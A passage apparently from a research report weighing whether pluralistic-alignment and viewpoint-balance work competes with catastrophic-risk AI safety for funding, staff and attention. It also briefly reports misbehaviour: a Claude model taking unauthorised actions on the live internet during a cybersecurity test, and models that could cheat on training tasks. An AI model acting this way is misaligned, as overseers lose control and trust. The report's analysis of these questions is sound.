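| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First round, announced February 2026 | Making AI act as intended | Mainly catastrophic-risk work, some use to both |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.33 million | 2025 round | Survival, freedom and fairness | Both |
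| OpenAI's democratic-inputs grants | $1 million | 2023 | Public input on rules for AI | Pluralism |
| Humanity AI | $500 million promised | Five years from October 2025 | Five areas of social policy | AI ethics, some public participation |
| AI Civics (paid for by Humanity AI) | $3 million | From May 2026 | Public voice in how AI develops | Public participation |

The Humanity AI pledge averages $100 million a year over its five years, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. The foundations can make their grants through their existing programmes, so some of the $500 million may be money they would have spent anyway. Pluralistic alignment has far less funding than either, so it is neglected by this measure, though not necessarily crowded out.

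### Ethics grants after the warnings of extinction

In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued that putting hypothetical existential harms ahead of present ones shifts resources and lawmakers' attention. Two months earlier, the Ford Foundation had given the League $1.33 million. This was one of several grants that Ford and the MacArthur Foundation made to AI ethics organisations in 2023, the year public warnings about extinction became common.

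| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Per year | Grant in 2023 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years | $0.11 million | $1.33 million over 3 years | $0.44 million |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over 3 years | $0.33 million | $1.10 million over 2 years | $0.55 million |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years | $0.10 million | $0.35 million over 2 years | $0.18 million |

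The yearly rate rose in all three cases, and for the League it nearly quadrupled. However, Ford had also given the League $0.20 million in 2020, and if that grant was for a single year, the 2023 rate was only about 2.2 times the 2020 rate. But the League's five-year grant from 2021 had not run out when the new one arrived, and if both continued, Ford was paying it about $0.56 million a year. MacArthur also gave the League $0.50 million over two years in 2023.

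In November 2023 ten foundations promised at least $200 million more for work on AI's present harms, though with no timeline, so warnings about existential risk did not end ethics funding within months.

But the grants don't show what Ford would have given if nobody had talked about extinction. If it would have given the League $0.60 million a year, the talk cost the League $0.16 million a year, even though its funding rose. If Ford would have given $0.30 million, the talk might have helped by $0.14 million, perhaps by making AI seem more urgent. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew attention to every kind of AI work, which would have raised these grants even without the warnings. Foundations can also take many months to decide, so some of the August grants may have been well advanced before the warnings began.

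At least one of these organisations continued to receive money. In May 2026, Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* listed $500,000 each for the Distributed AI Research Institute and the AI Now Institute, without saying how long either grant would last. If the Distributed AI Research Institute's grant covers one year, it roughly matches Ford's 2023 rate, but if it covers two, the yearly amount is less than half that rate. The League and AI for the People were not among the first recipients, although the Humanity AI coalition planned to award a further $10 million through an open call.

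All of this concerns AI ethics, and Ford and MacArthur were never likely to spend the money on preventing extinction. Even a fall in their grants would therefore have been weak evidence about whether pluralistic alignment competes with existential-safety research for funding.

### One funder with both aims

Crowding out would be much easier to see in a single organisation that funded both fields from a fixed budget. Suppose a fund always gives away $20 million a year. One year it adds $2 million for pluralism, cuts catastrophic-risk work by $0.5 million and cuts everything else by $1.5 million. If the applications had not otherwise changed, c would be 0.25. If the fund had instead raised an extra $2 million, it could have paid for the new pluralism work without cutting other grants.

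A good case would also need some record of what the fund would otherwise have chosen, such as a ranked list of applications. Without one, readers couldn't rule out that a grant ended because the recipient closed or stopped asking for money. No published case found for this report or cited by either camp meets these conditions, in either direction.

The closest is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and long-standing donor to existential safety, on grants. Its evaluators work in one of three tracks, called Main, Freedom and Fairness. Each estimates how much good every additional dollar would do at each organisation. Tallinn says how much he values deferring to each evaluator, software combines the answers into a set of grants, and he can adjust the result. A simulated evaluator also averages everyone's estimates.

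The 2024 results come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the 2025 results come from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Who recommended the grants | 2024, $ million | Share | 2025, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 11.78 | 62% | 14.97 | 44% |
| Freedom track | 3.29 | 17% | 13.99 | 41% |
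| Fairness track | 2.26 | 12% | 1.80 | 5% |
| Simulated average evaluator | 1.69 | 9% | 3.58 | 10% |
| Total | 19.01 | | 34.33 | |

Fairness seems at first to have lost out. The Fairness evaluators recommended $0.46 million less than the year before, while the total rose by 81%. Their recommendations also fell short of the $2–4 million the fund had expected. If they had kept their 12% share of the total, they would have recommended about $4.1 million.

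The budget wasn't fixed, however. The fund had estimated $10–20 million for the whole 2025 round and far exceeded that, so more money for one track didn't require less for another. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was a promise to match other people's donations, which might never be made.

The tracks are also a poor guide to what the grants are for. The Freedom evaluators recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work and which is clearly an existential-safety organization. When the fund sorted the 2025 money by applicants' stated aims, $14.31 million, or 42% of the total, went to applications that targeted fairness, alone or together with freedom. Only 5% of the total came from Fairness evaluators.

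Grants to individual organisations give a closer measure of the fund's support for pluralistic alignment. In 2024 the fund recommended $538,000 for the AI Objectives Institute and $145,000 for the Meaning Alignment Institute, which works on how AI can learn human values. In 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute got $149,000, the AI & Democracy Foundation $195,000 and the Plurality Institute $100,000. The total for these four organisations fell from $683,000 to $444,000, while funding for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, rose from $204,000 to $548,000.

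The whole fall is due to one organisation, the AI Objectives Institute, which isn't on the 2025 list and may not have applied. Without it, the pluralism total roughly tripled. A critic of existential safety would predict the overall pattern, but three or four grants are too few to show what Tallinn or his evaluators prefer.

The fund could estimate c for its own grants, because the evaluators' figures are already in its software. It could remove the pluralism applicants, keep the total the same, and run the process again. If $300,000 of the $444,000 then went to catastrophic-risk organisations, c would be about 0.68. It could also remove a group of catastrophic-risk applicants and see how much of their money went to pluralism. Nobody outside the fund can do this, because the published announcements give only the final recommendations.

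Even without such a run, the amounts limit how much harm pluralism could have done to existential-safety research. If all of the $444,000 would otherwise have gone to preventing catastrophe, the loss would be about 1.3% of Tallinn's round and less than 0.05% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Pluralism could have lost much more relative to its size. If just 1% of the rest of Tallinn's round would otherwise have gone to these pluralism organisations, they would have received about 76% more.

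### How many people work on each

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most detailed recent count of people, estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in September 2025 and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, counting two half-time staff as one. An earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. These figures cover AI safety as a whole, including people working on the misuse of AI and other dangers short of extinction.

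The count is rough. It lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and includes some AI ethics organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, with 15 people each. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of very powerful AI. Another reader, who does technical safety research at a university, thought the errors mostly made the count too low, because the list leaves out many academics whose organisations don't call themselves AI safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses even more roughly that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

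No comparable count of pluralistic alignment researchers seems to exist. The safety list includes 27 of them, about 2% of its total: 16 at the AI Objectives Institute, 3 at the Meaning Alignment Institute, and 8 in the research group of Vincent Conitzer, who has argued that social choice should guide alignment. The true number of pluralism researchers must be higher, since the list omits the Collective Intelligence Project and most of the university and company researchers who write papers on pluralism. Still, the list shows that some people already belong to both fields, and that a survey of "AI safety staff" may include pluralism researchers who are not identified as such.

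### Skills and ways in

The largest groups on the technical safety list study the safety of language models, investigate how the models work internally, or do a mix of experimental work such as testing their resistance to attack. Most of these jobs need someone who can train or test a model. Pluralism needs such people too, but it also employs many who couldn't do that work. In 2024 the Collective Intelligence Project took on Taiwan's former digital minister, a neuroscientist as research director, a communications specialist with a background in urban planning, and an engineer who had worked at Stripe, Meta and Twitter. Of the four, the engineer is the most likely to have had the option of a technical safety job.

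Existential safety has its own training programs. MATS, one of the best known, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) reports that MATS admits 4–7% of applicants and that more than 80% of former participants say they work full-time in AI safety and security. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships of this kind in 2026, around twice the number of staff in the 2025 count. Pluralism seems to have nothing on this scale. People enter it from computer science departments, political science, public service or the companies.

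No fellowship appears to aim to place people in both fields, but one employer, the UK AI Safety Institute (as it was then called), has done work in both. Staff of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, founded two teams there, one on AI's effects on society and one on AI and democracy. The nonprofit describes this as a way to build the government's ability to test and shape AI. In its report, it doesn't say whether the teams used money and posts that the institute would otherwise have given to catastrophic-risk testing, or whether the government paid extra for them.

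The nonprofit's founders also wanted help from people concerned about existential risk. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Siddarth, Huang and Wang invited readers to collaborate and said they expected useful shared skills and connections, as well as "productive worldview disagreements". Such an invitation could bring new people into pluralism or divert a few from catastrophic-risk work.

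### The researcher who could do either

Substitution is most likely among machine-learning researchers, such as the engineer who could either train models on diverse preferences or join a catastrophic-risk team. Whether her choice matters to catastrophic-risk work depends partly on who would take the job she turned down. Let a be the chance that she would otherwise have worked on catastrophic risk, and r the share of her work there that a replacement would do. If the replacement would otherwise have been outside the field, then

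c = a(1 − r).

Suppose a is 0.5. For a junior researcher competing with many equally good applicants, r might be 0.9, which makes c only 0.05. For a senior researcher who is hard to replace, r might be 0.4, which makes c 0.3. With the spillover of 0.1 used earlier, the junior researcher's move into pluralism would slightly increase catastrophic-risk work, while the senior researcher's move would reduce it. These numbers are invented, but the contrast fits hiring conditions in 2026. Fellowships turn away most applicants, while organisations struggle to find experienced researchers who can work unsupervised and guide new ones.

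The pull may now be stronger in the other direction, from pluralism to safety. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to pay higher salaries so that they can compete for the best people, and to budget for more computing power. A pluralism nonprofit funded by grants of $100,000 or $200,000 can't match that. If it loses its only machine-learning engineer to a safety organisation, it may have to abandon the project, while the safety organisation gains one more engineer among dozens. But AI companies are still the main competitors for such engineers, and she might have left for one of them anyway.

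Nobody has published figures on how many researchers move between the two fields. A survey could ask machine-learning researchers in each field what other offers they had when they took their current job. It could also ask the employers they turned down whom they hired instead.

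## Do AI companies and governments trade viewpoint balance against catastrophic-risk work?

Employers could answer part of this question without a survey. A large AI company funds work on political balance and on catastrophic risk from the same revenue and runs both on the same computers, so a manager can move an engineer from one to the other without asking a donor. A government can similarly tell a public institute which risks to study. Companies publish a lot about the results of both kinds of work but very little about what either costs. Governments have been more open about their priorities, and those announced by the British and American governments in 2025 were very different.

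### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political balance

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. Their wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question is why the country is funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one is why the military isn't stopping an invasion. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (perfectly objective) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

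The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions reduced objectivity the most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias, partly because, as it notes, few people ask politically slanted questions. If, hypothetically, one response in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

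A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead compared a model's answers to matching requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy and one supporting the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness.

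On Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treats these four scores as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged the opposing view, which Opus 4.1 did 46% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 35%. A model can therefore score well on even-handedness by writing equally one-sided essays for opposing positions.

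In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, Anthropic's main score is closer to a test of steerable pluralism, because it mostly checks whether the model gives equally thorough help to whichever side the user picks. OpenAI's test is closer to one of Overton pluralism, because an answer should normally cover several legitimate views even if the user doesn't ask for them. Neither company checks whether a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population. Both tests measure only part of viewpoint balance, because they centre on American politics and arrange it along one line from left to right, which has no obvious place for a voter who opposes both abortion and the death penalty.

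Each company used its own model to grade its own models. Anthropic checked for favouritism by having GPT-5 grade some of the same answers, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the check covered 250 prompts and the graders differed most on Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one was pleasant but didn't do what the user had asked. The check is better evidence of consistency than of fairness, because two models that agree may still miss the same problems.

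Anthropic has kept using the test, and scores are now close to the maximum. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on a machine-run news site, reports that Anthropic scored its three Claude 5.5 models at 99% in October 2026. The site found no statement of how many pairs Anthropic used or what graded them. It ran 36 pairs of its own on two of the three models, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed 34 to 36 of them. This makes a gross imbalance unlikely on the kind of question tested, but it can't confirm the 99%, because with so few pairs even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

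Running such a test again costs little because models write and grade the answers, and 1,350 pairs means 2,700 answers, a trivial load for a company with millions of users. Some of the remedies are cheap too. Anthropic tells Claude to be even-handed in its system prompt, the instructions a model reads before each conversation, and reports that these can make a substantial difference. Most of the expense is probably in designing a test and in training. A version that covered India's parties as well as America's, or tested long conversations instead of single answers, would need staff who could otherwise do other work.

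### Both kinds of work in one system card

When AI developers release a model, they publish a "system card" that reports how it did in testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers both political balance and catastrophic risk. The two are the same model, but Fable, which is for general use, has more safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology than Mythos, which is for vetted users.

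| Subject | Pages | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | 70–72 | 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5 |
| Biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, risk from misalignment | 14–44 | Could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but can't replace the rare experts whom a new weapon would need; catastrophic risk from misalignment "low", formerly "very low" |
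| Cyberattack and defence | 45–58 | Strongest overall cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released |
| Alignment | 90–138 | Slightly more misaligned behaviour than Opus 5, less than Mythos 5 |

Political balance gets about 3 pages, and the other three subjects get 94. The gap would shrink somewhat without the alignment pages on ordinary matters such as factual errors. It would grow if the count included Anthropic's separate *Risk Report* (2026), which examines at length how a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. The report has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

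These page counts are not a reliable measure of spending. A trial with human volunteers can take months and fill only a paragraph, while three large charts from an automated test fill most of the pages on political balance. Length also depends on the law, because Anthropic has to satisfy Californian and European rules on assessing severe risks from AI. The same card has 27 pages on the model's welfare, nine times as many as on political balance, but that does not show that Anthropic spends nine times as much on it.

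Mythos 5.1 became more even-handed, mainly on requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user, at the same time as Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. Anthropic attributes the higher estimate to uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. That explanation doesn't involve political balance, so the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic traded safety for balance.

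A trade-off within training is harder to rule out. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5, and refusals count against a model in this test. It also gave bad responses to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and without a system prompt it did worse than Mythos 5 in long conversations about biological weapons. A general shift towards doing what users ask could have caused both changes. If so, the spillover from viewpoint balance to catastrophic-risk work would be negative. Anthropic doesn't draw this connection, and the system prompt helped close the gaps.

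The next model gives the idea only weak support. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 and again slightly worse at handling single harmful requests. This time the decline was mainly on questions about illegal drugs, and the model improved in conversations about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports the best results of any model so far on the company's automated alignment audit. Comparing two models that differ in hundreds of ways can't show whether balance and safety conflict. An experiment could test this by training two copies of a model, rewarding only one for political even-handedness, and giving both the same biological weapons tests.

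Even a company that published its budgets might not separate the two kinds of work. In a study of whether Claude could find its own remedies for alignment failures, Anthropic mentions political bias as an example of a failure it didn't measure. If "alignment" is used this way, money for it could pay for viewpoint balance. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy as the areas most in need of improvement. Viewpoint balance isn't listed, but it could come under alignment, which Anthropic describes partly as getting models to follow its constitution, the document that sets out Claude's values.

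### Where the staff and computing came from

Companies have disclosed almost nothing about the labour behind political balance, and the available numbers are all for catastrophic-risk work. OpenAI says its evaluation resulted from "a months-long effort" but doesn't say how many people worked on it. Elsewhere it mentions several months of feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum, again without a figure.

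In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". The promise didn't cover compute OpenAI secured later, so if its total grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

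Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never come close to providing the promised 20%.

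The timing of OpenAI's pluralism work is weak evidence of crowding out. In January 2024, four months before the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to bring public input into its models. The Superalignment team, the best-known catastrophic-risk team in the industry, was then failing to get the computing it had been promised. But Leike blamed products for the shortfall, and the new team could hardly have caused it, because surveys and public consultations use very few processors compared with experiments on training large models. The new team might have taken a few salaried posts, which would be a much smaller effect.

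Anthropic's case is more recent and better documented. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in early April 2026 that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved from pretraining (the first stage of training, on vast amounts of text) and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

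The engineers came from product work, and Anthropic mentions nobody from work on political balance, so by the test for crowding out, the share taken from pluralism looks close to zero. That isn't quite certain, because Anthropic also writes that the effort took priority over other work, "including research", where necessary. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude in traits such as political fairness, and one or two of the researchers who moved may have worked on that. The company also froze changes to its production training environments for about a month that spring to fix tasks on which models could cheat, and the freeze could have delayed fairness training along with everything else.

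Not all 150 engineers moved to catastrophic-risk work, either. Keeping a service running and protecting customers' data are ordinary work for a software company. Preventing the theft of a model that can find weaknesses in critical software is much closer to preventing catastrophe, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the engineers worked on that.

At both companies, safety competed with commercial work for resources. According to Leike, OpenAI prioritized products over safety. Anthropic put safety ahead of products for a few months. Neither case rules out less visible shifts of resources between pluralism and safety. For example, a manager with one vacancy who had to choose between testing for religious fairness and testing for deception would leave no public record of the choice.

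### Britain puts security first

The British government has been more open than any AI company about ranking serious risks above bias and freedom of speech. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute would instead concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

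"Bias" in this announcement is broader than viewpoint balance. In British debates about AI, it usually means unfair treatment by race, sex or disability, which is an AI ethics issue. Freedom of speech is closer to pluralistic alignment, since a model that refuses to discuss a lawful opinion is less useful to the people who hold it. The decision is therefore direct evidence about the proxy but only partial evidence about pluralism.

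The announcement is also evidence about the institute's mandate. In it, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change. If he was right, the government was describing what the institute already did and moved nobody. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, two of whom study bias, and a minister announces that it will no longer focus on bias. Those two might move to biosecurity, finish their project, or stay where they are under a new job title. The announcement would read the same in all three cases. Only staffing records could show whether the real institute's teams on society and democracy shrank.

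A mandate can still greatly affect work that hasn't begun. An official who wants to hire five people to test whether chatbots treat Muslims and atheists equally well now has to explain why the institute should do something its minister has ruled out. If those people are never hired, pluralism would lose five jobs that wouldn't appear in any count of people who moved.

The institute's work in 2026 fits its new name. Anthropic's August post describes a cybersecurity test at the institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported these actions on 4 August.

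### Washington puts ideological bias first

The US government seemed to choose the opposite order of priority. In March 2025, Wired reported that a revised agreement for outside researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". This is the clearest case of a government putting a form of viewpoint balance above safety in writing. The agreement also put it above AI ethics, so the two communities that accuse each other of taking resources both had their work given lower priority.

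The ranking lasted about three months in that form. In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the body's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used to justify censorship and regulation, but CAISI kept much of its safety remit, and its list of risks was close to Britain's. Anthropic has since thanked both CAISI and the British institute for rigorously testing its safeguards.

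CAISI has also studied political content and security together. Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek measured how easily attackers could hijack them and how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found them weak on both. One team with one budget produced both results, so the two subjects can share staff and equipment. However, the political tests checked for a foreign government's claims, which is very different from testing whether a model is fair to Americans who disagree with one another.

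Political neutrality meanwhile became a condition of selling language models to the US government. The order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors can largely show compliance by providing documents they may already have, such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and don't have to hand over the model's weights. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies to comply.

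The order probably encouraged companies to publish their tests. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's evaluation as a response to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", but the campaign can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had trained Claude in political fairness since early 2024 and had reported on political bias since February 2025. The order's most likely effect on catastrophic-risk work is to take up some time of the people who prepare government contracts. A company could also move safety researchers off their projects to satisfy a federal buyer, but no published case shows this.

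The American documents don't rank these priorities consistently. The administration put ideological bias first in March and weapons and cyberattacks first in June, then made ideological neutrality a purchasing rule in July. A government can pursue all of these at once, because writing purchasing rules and testing whether AI models help with nerve agents use different staff. Britain's announcement does rank bias and security risks, because it excludes one of them from the work of a single institute.

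### Why neutrality by order is not pluralism

The American order has something in common with pluralistic alignment, since it leaves room for steerable models. It calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" but lets a developer build in a partisan judgement if the user asked for it or can readily see it. A government is also entitled to decide what it buys, and few taxpayers want a benefits office's chatbot to lecture them. The worry about a left-wing lean has some support, since OpenAI found that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity the most.

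But the order also names ideas it regards as threats to neutrality. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma that includes concepts such as "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) observes that the order's definition of political bias leans towards the government's own position on disputed questions. If someone asks why black American families have less wealth than white ones, an Overton pluralistic model would present the explanations conservatives prefer alongside the effects of past and present discrimination, which much of the public and many scholars believe in. A developer anxious to keep a federal contract might train the model to leave out discrimination, even though the order doesn't clearly require that, since presenting a view differs from favouring it.

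Neutrality could be judged by a test that no government controls. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support". Under that standard, progressives could judge how a model explains systemic racism, and conservatives could judge how it explains their objections to the idea. The model would fail if either group thought it had been caricatured, regardless of the president's opinion of either view.

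Procedural pluralism would also require giving the people affected a say in what counts as neutral. Under the order, the executive branch decides this and can change its decision without consulting them. A later president could keep the word "neutral" but replace the list of dogmas, perhaps with one that includes scepticism about climate change. Companies that sell to the government would then have to retrain their models or rewrite their system prompts, even if public opinion had not changed.

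## Does talk of one danger draw public attention from the other?

Governments set priorities partly in response to what voters and journalists worry about, so either kind of research could lose support in public debate before governments set budgets. Most people who say that one danger distracts from the other argue that talk of extinction obscures AI's present harms, so almost all the evidence concerns AI ethics, which serves here as a proxy for pluralistic alignment.

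### Where would the attention come from?

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That July, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explained how such warnings could do harm. People and institutions have limited attention. A government passes only so many laws a year, and academics can't study every risk at once. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so public debate tends to focus on a few subjects. If famous scientists warn of extinction, regulators and researchers will spend more time on it and have less left for surveillance, biased decisions and AI's effect on workers.

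Attention is finite, but that doesn't show which subject loses the attention that extinction gains. If a parliamentary committee has 100 hours a year and triples the time it spends on extinction, the extra hours could come from any other subject it covers.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Hours on extinction from AI | Hours on AI's present harms | Hours on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warnings | 5 | 15 | 80 |
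| The extra time comes from AI's present harms | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| The extra time comes from other subjects | 15 | 15 | 70 |
| The warnings raise interest in every danger of AI | 15 | 30 | 55 |

The committee has 100 hours in every row, but the distraction claim is true only in the second. In the last row, the committee doubles the time it spends on present harms, but their share of its AI work falls from 75% to 67%, so a critic who looked only at shares would wrongly conclude that a distraction had occurred. Cue-taking gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes over the others, since people who copy their neighbours' interest in AI may go on to ask about bias.

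Richards and colleagues also expect talk of extinction to distract from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. If they are right, some of the attention extinction gains comes from those issues rather than from AI's present harms. They concede that discussing rogue superintelligence draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, but they fear that using such an emotive subject may backfire.

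They claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known risks and that "The converse is not true." Finite attention can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on biased mortgage software is also an hour not spent on preventing extinction. Their reason seems to be that they think AI could cause extinction only after a series of visible steps, such as the automation of the whole economy, and that dealing with present problems along the way would help prevent it. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive with little warning will expect work on present problems to help much less, and will think the converse is often true.

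### What people think after reading about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individual readers in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated outcomes in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how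 large their impact would be.

| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of the existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
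| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A P-value is the chance of finding an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, a few would look significant by chance.

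The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harm mostly stayed level or rose slightly. The exception was the May result for impact, which fell by 0.42 points, as the distraction claim predicts. This was the largest of the effects on a ten-point scale, but it didn't recur in June, when the result was a rise of 0.11. Sampling error alone would seldom produce so wide a gap, so differences between the experiments may have contributed. For example, half of May's participants were British, and each participant in May rated one statement about immediate harm, while those in June rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points.

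Hoes and Gilardi don't give numerical intervals for these effects, but the unadjusted P-values imply approximate ones. In June the 95% interval ran from about −0.18 to +0.40 for the impact of immediate harm and from about −0.18 to +0.32 for its likelihood. A fall of more than a fifth of a point out of ten is therefore unlikely for the June sample. This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss other dangers.

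Participants in June also thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of both about equally. Many of them may not have pictured extinction when they answered, since it would be strange to think extinction is no worse than biased software.

Reading five headlines is also very different from following the news for months. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the experiments, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". With the qualifier "automatically", her claim fits the data better than the flat denial in the article's title.

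The immediate harms in these experiments, which included biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, are AI ethics concerns. Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask whether people cared less about whose values AI follows or whether it treats opposing views fairly. Someone could stay just as worried about losing their job to AI but stop caring whether a chatbot treats Catholics fairly.

The researchers did measure two things that would help supply the missing step in the argument from finite attention. In the earlier experiments they asked people how important other problems in society were, which could show whether talk of extinction draws attention from problems outside AI. They also had people rank outcomes against one another. But the article gives results only for capability, likelihood and impact.

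### Searches and followers in 2023

Survey respondents answer questions about dangers they might not otherwise have thought about that day, whereas internet searches show what people look up unprompted. In late 2023, an AI governance analyst who leans towards the existential-risk side used Google data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in extinction affected searches for 14 subjects, people and organisations connected with present harms.

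The analyst assumes that general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and, say, algorithmic bias. Interest in extinction may also affect interest in bias. Anything else that influences searches for one term must be independent of whatever else influences searches for the other.

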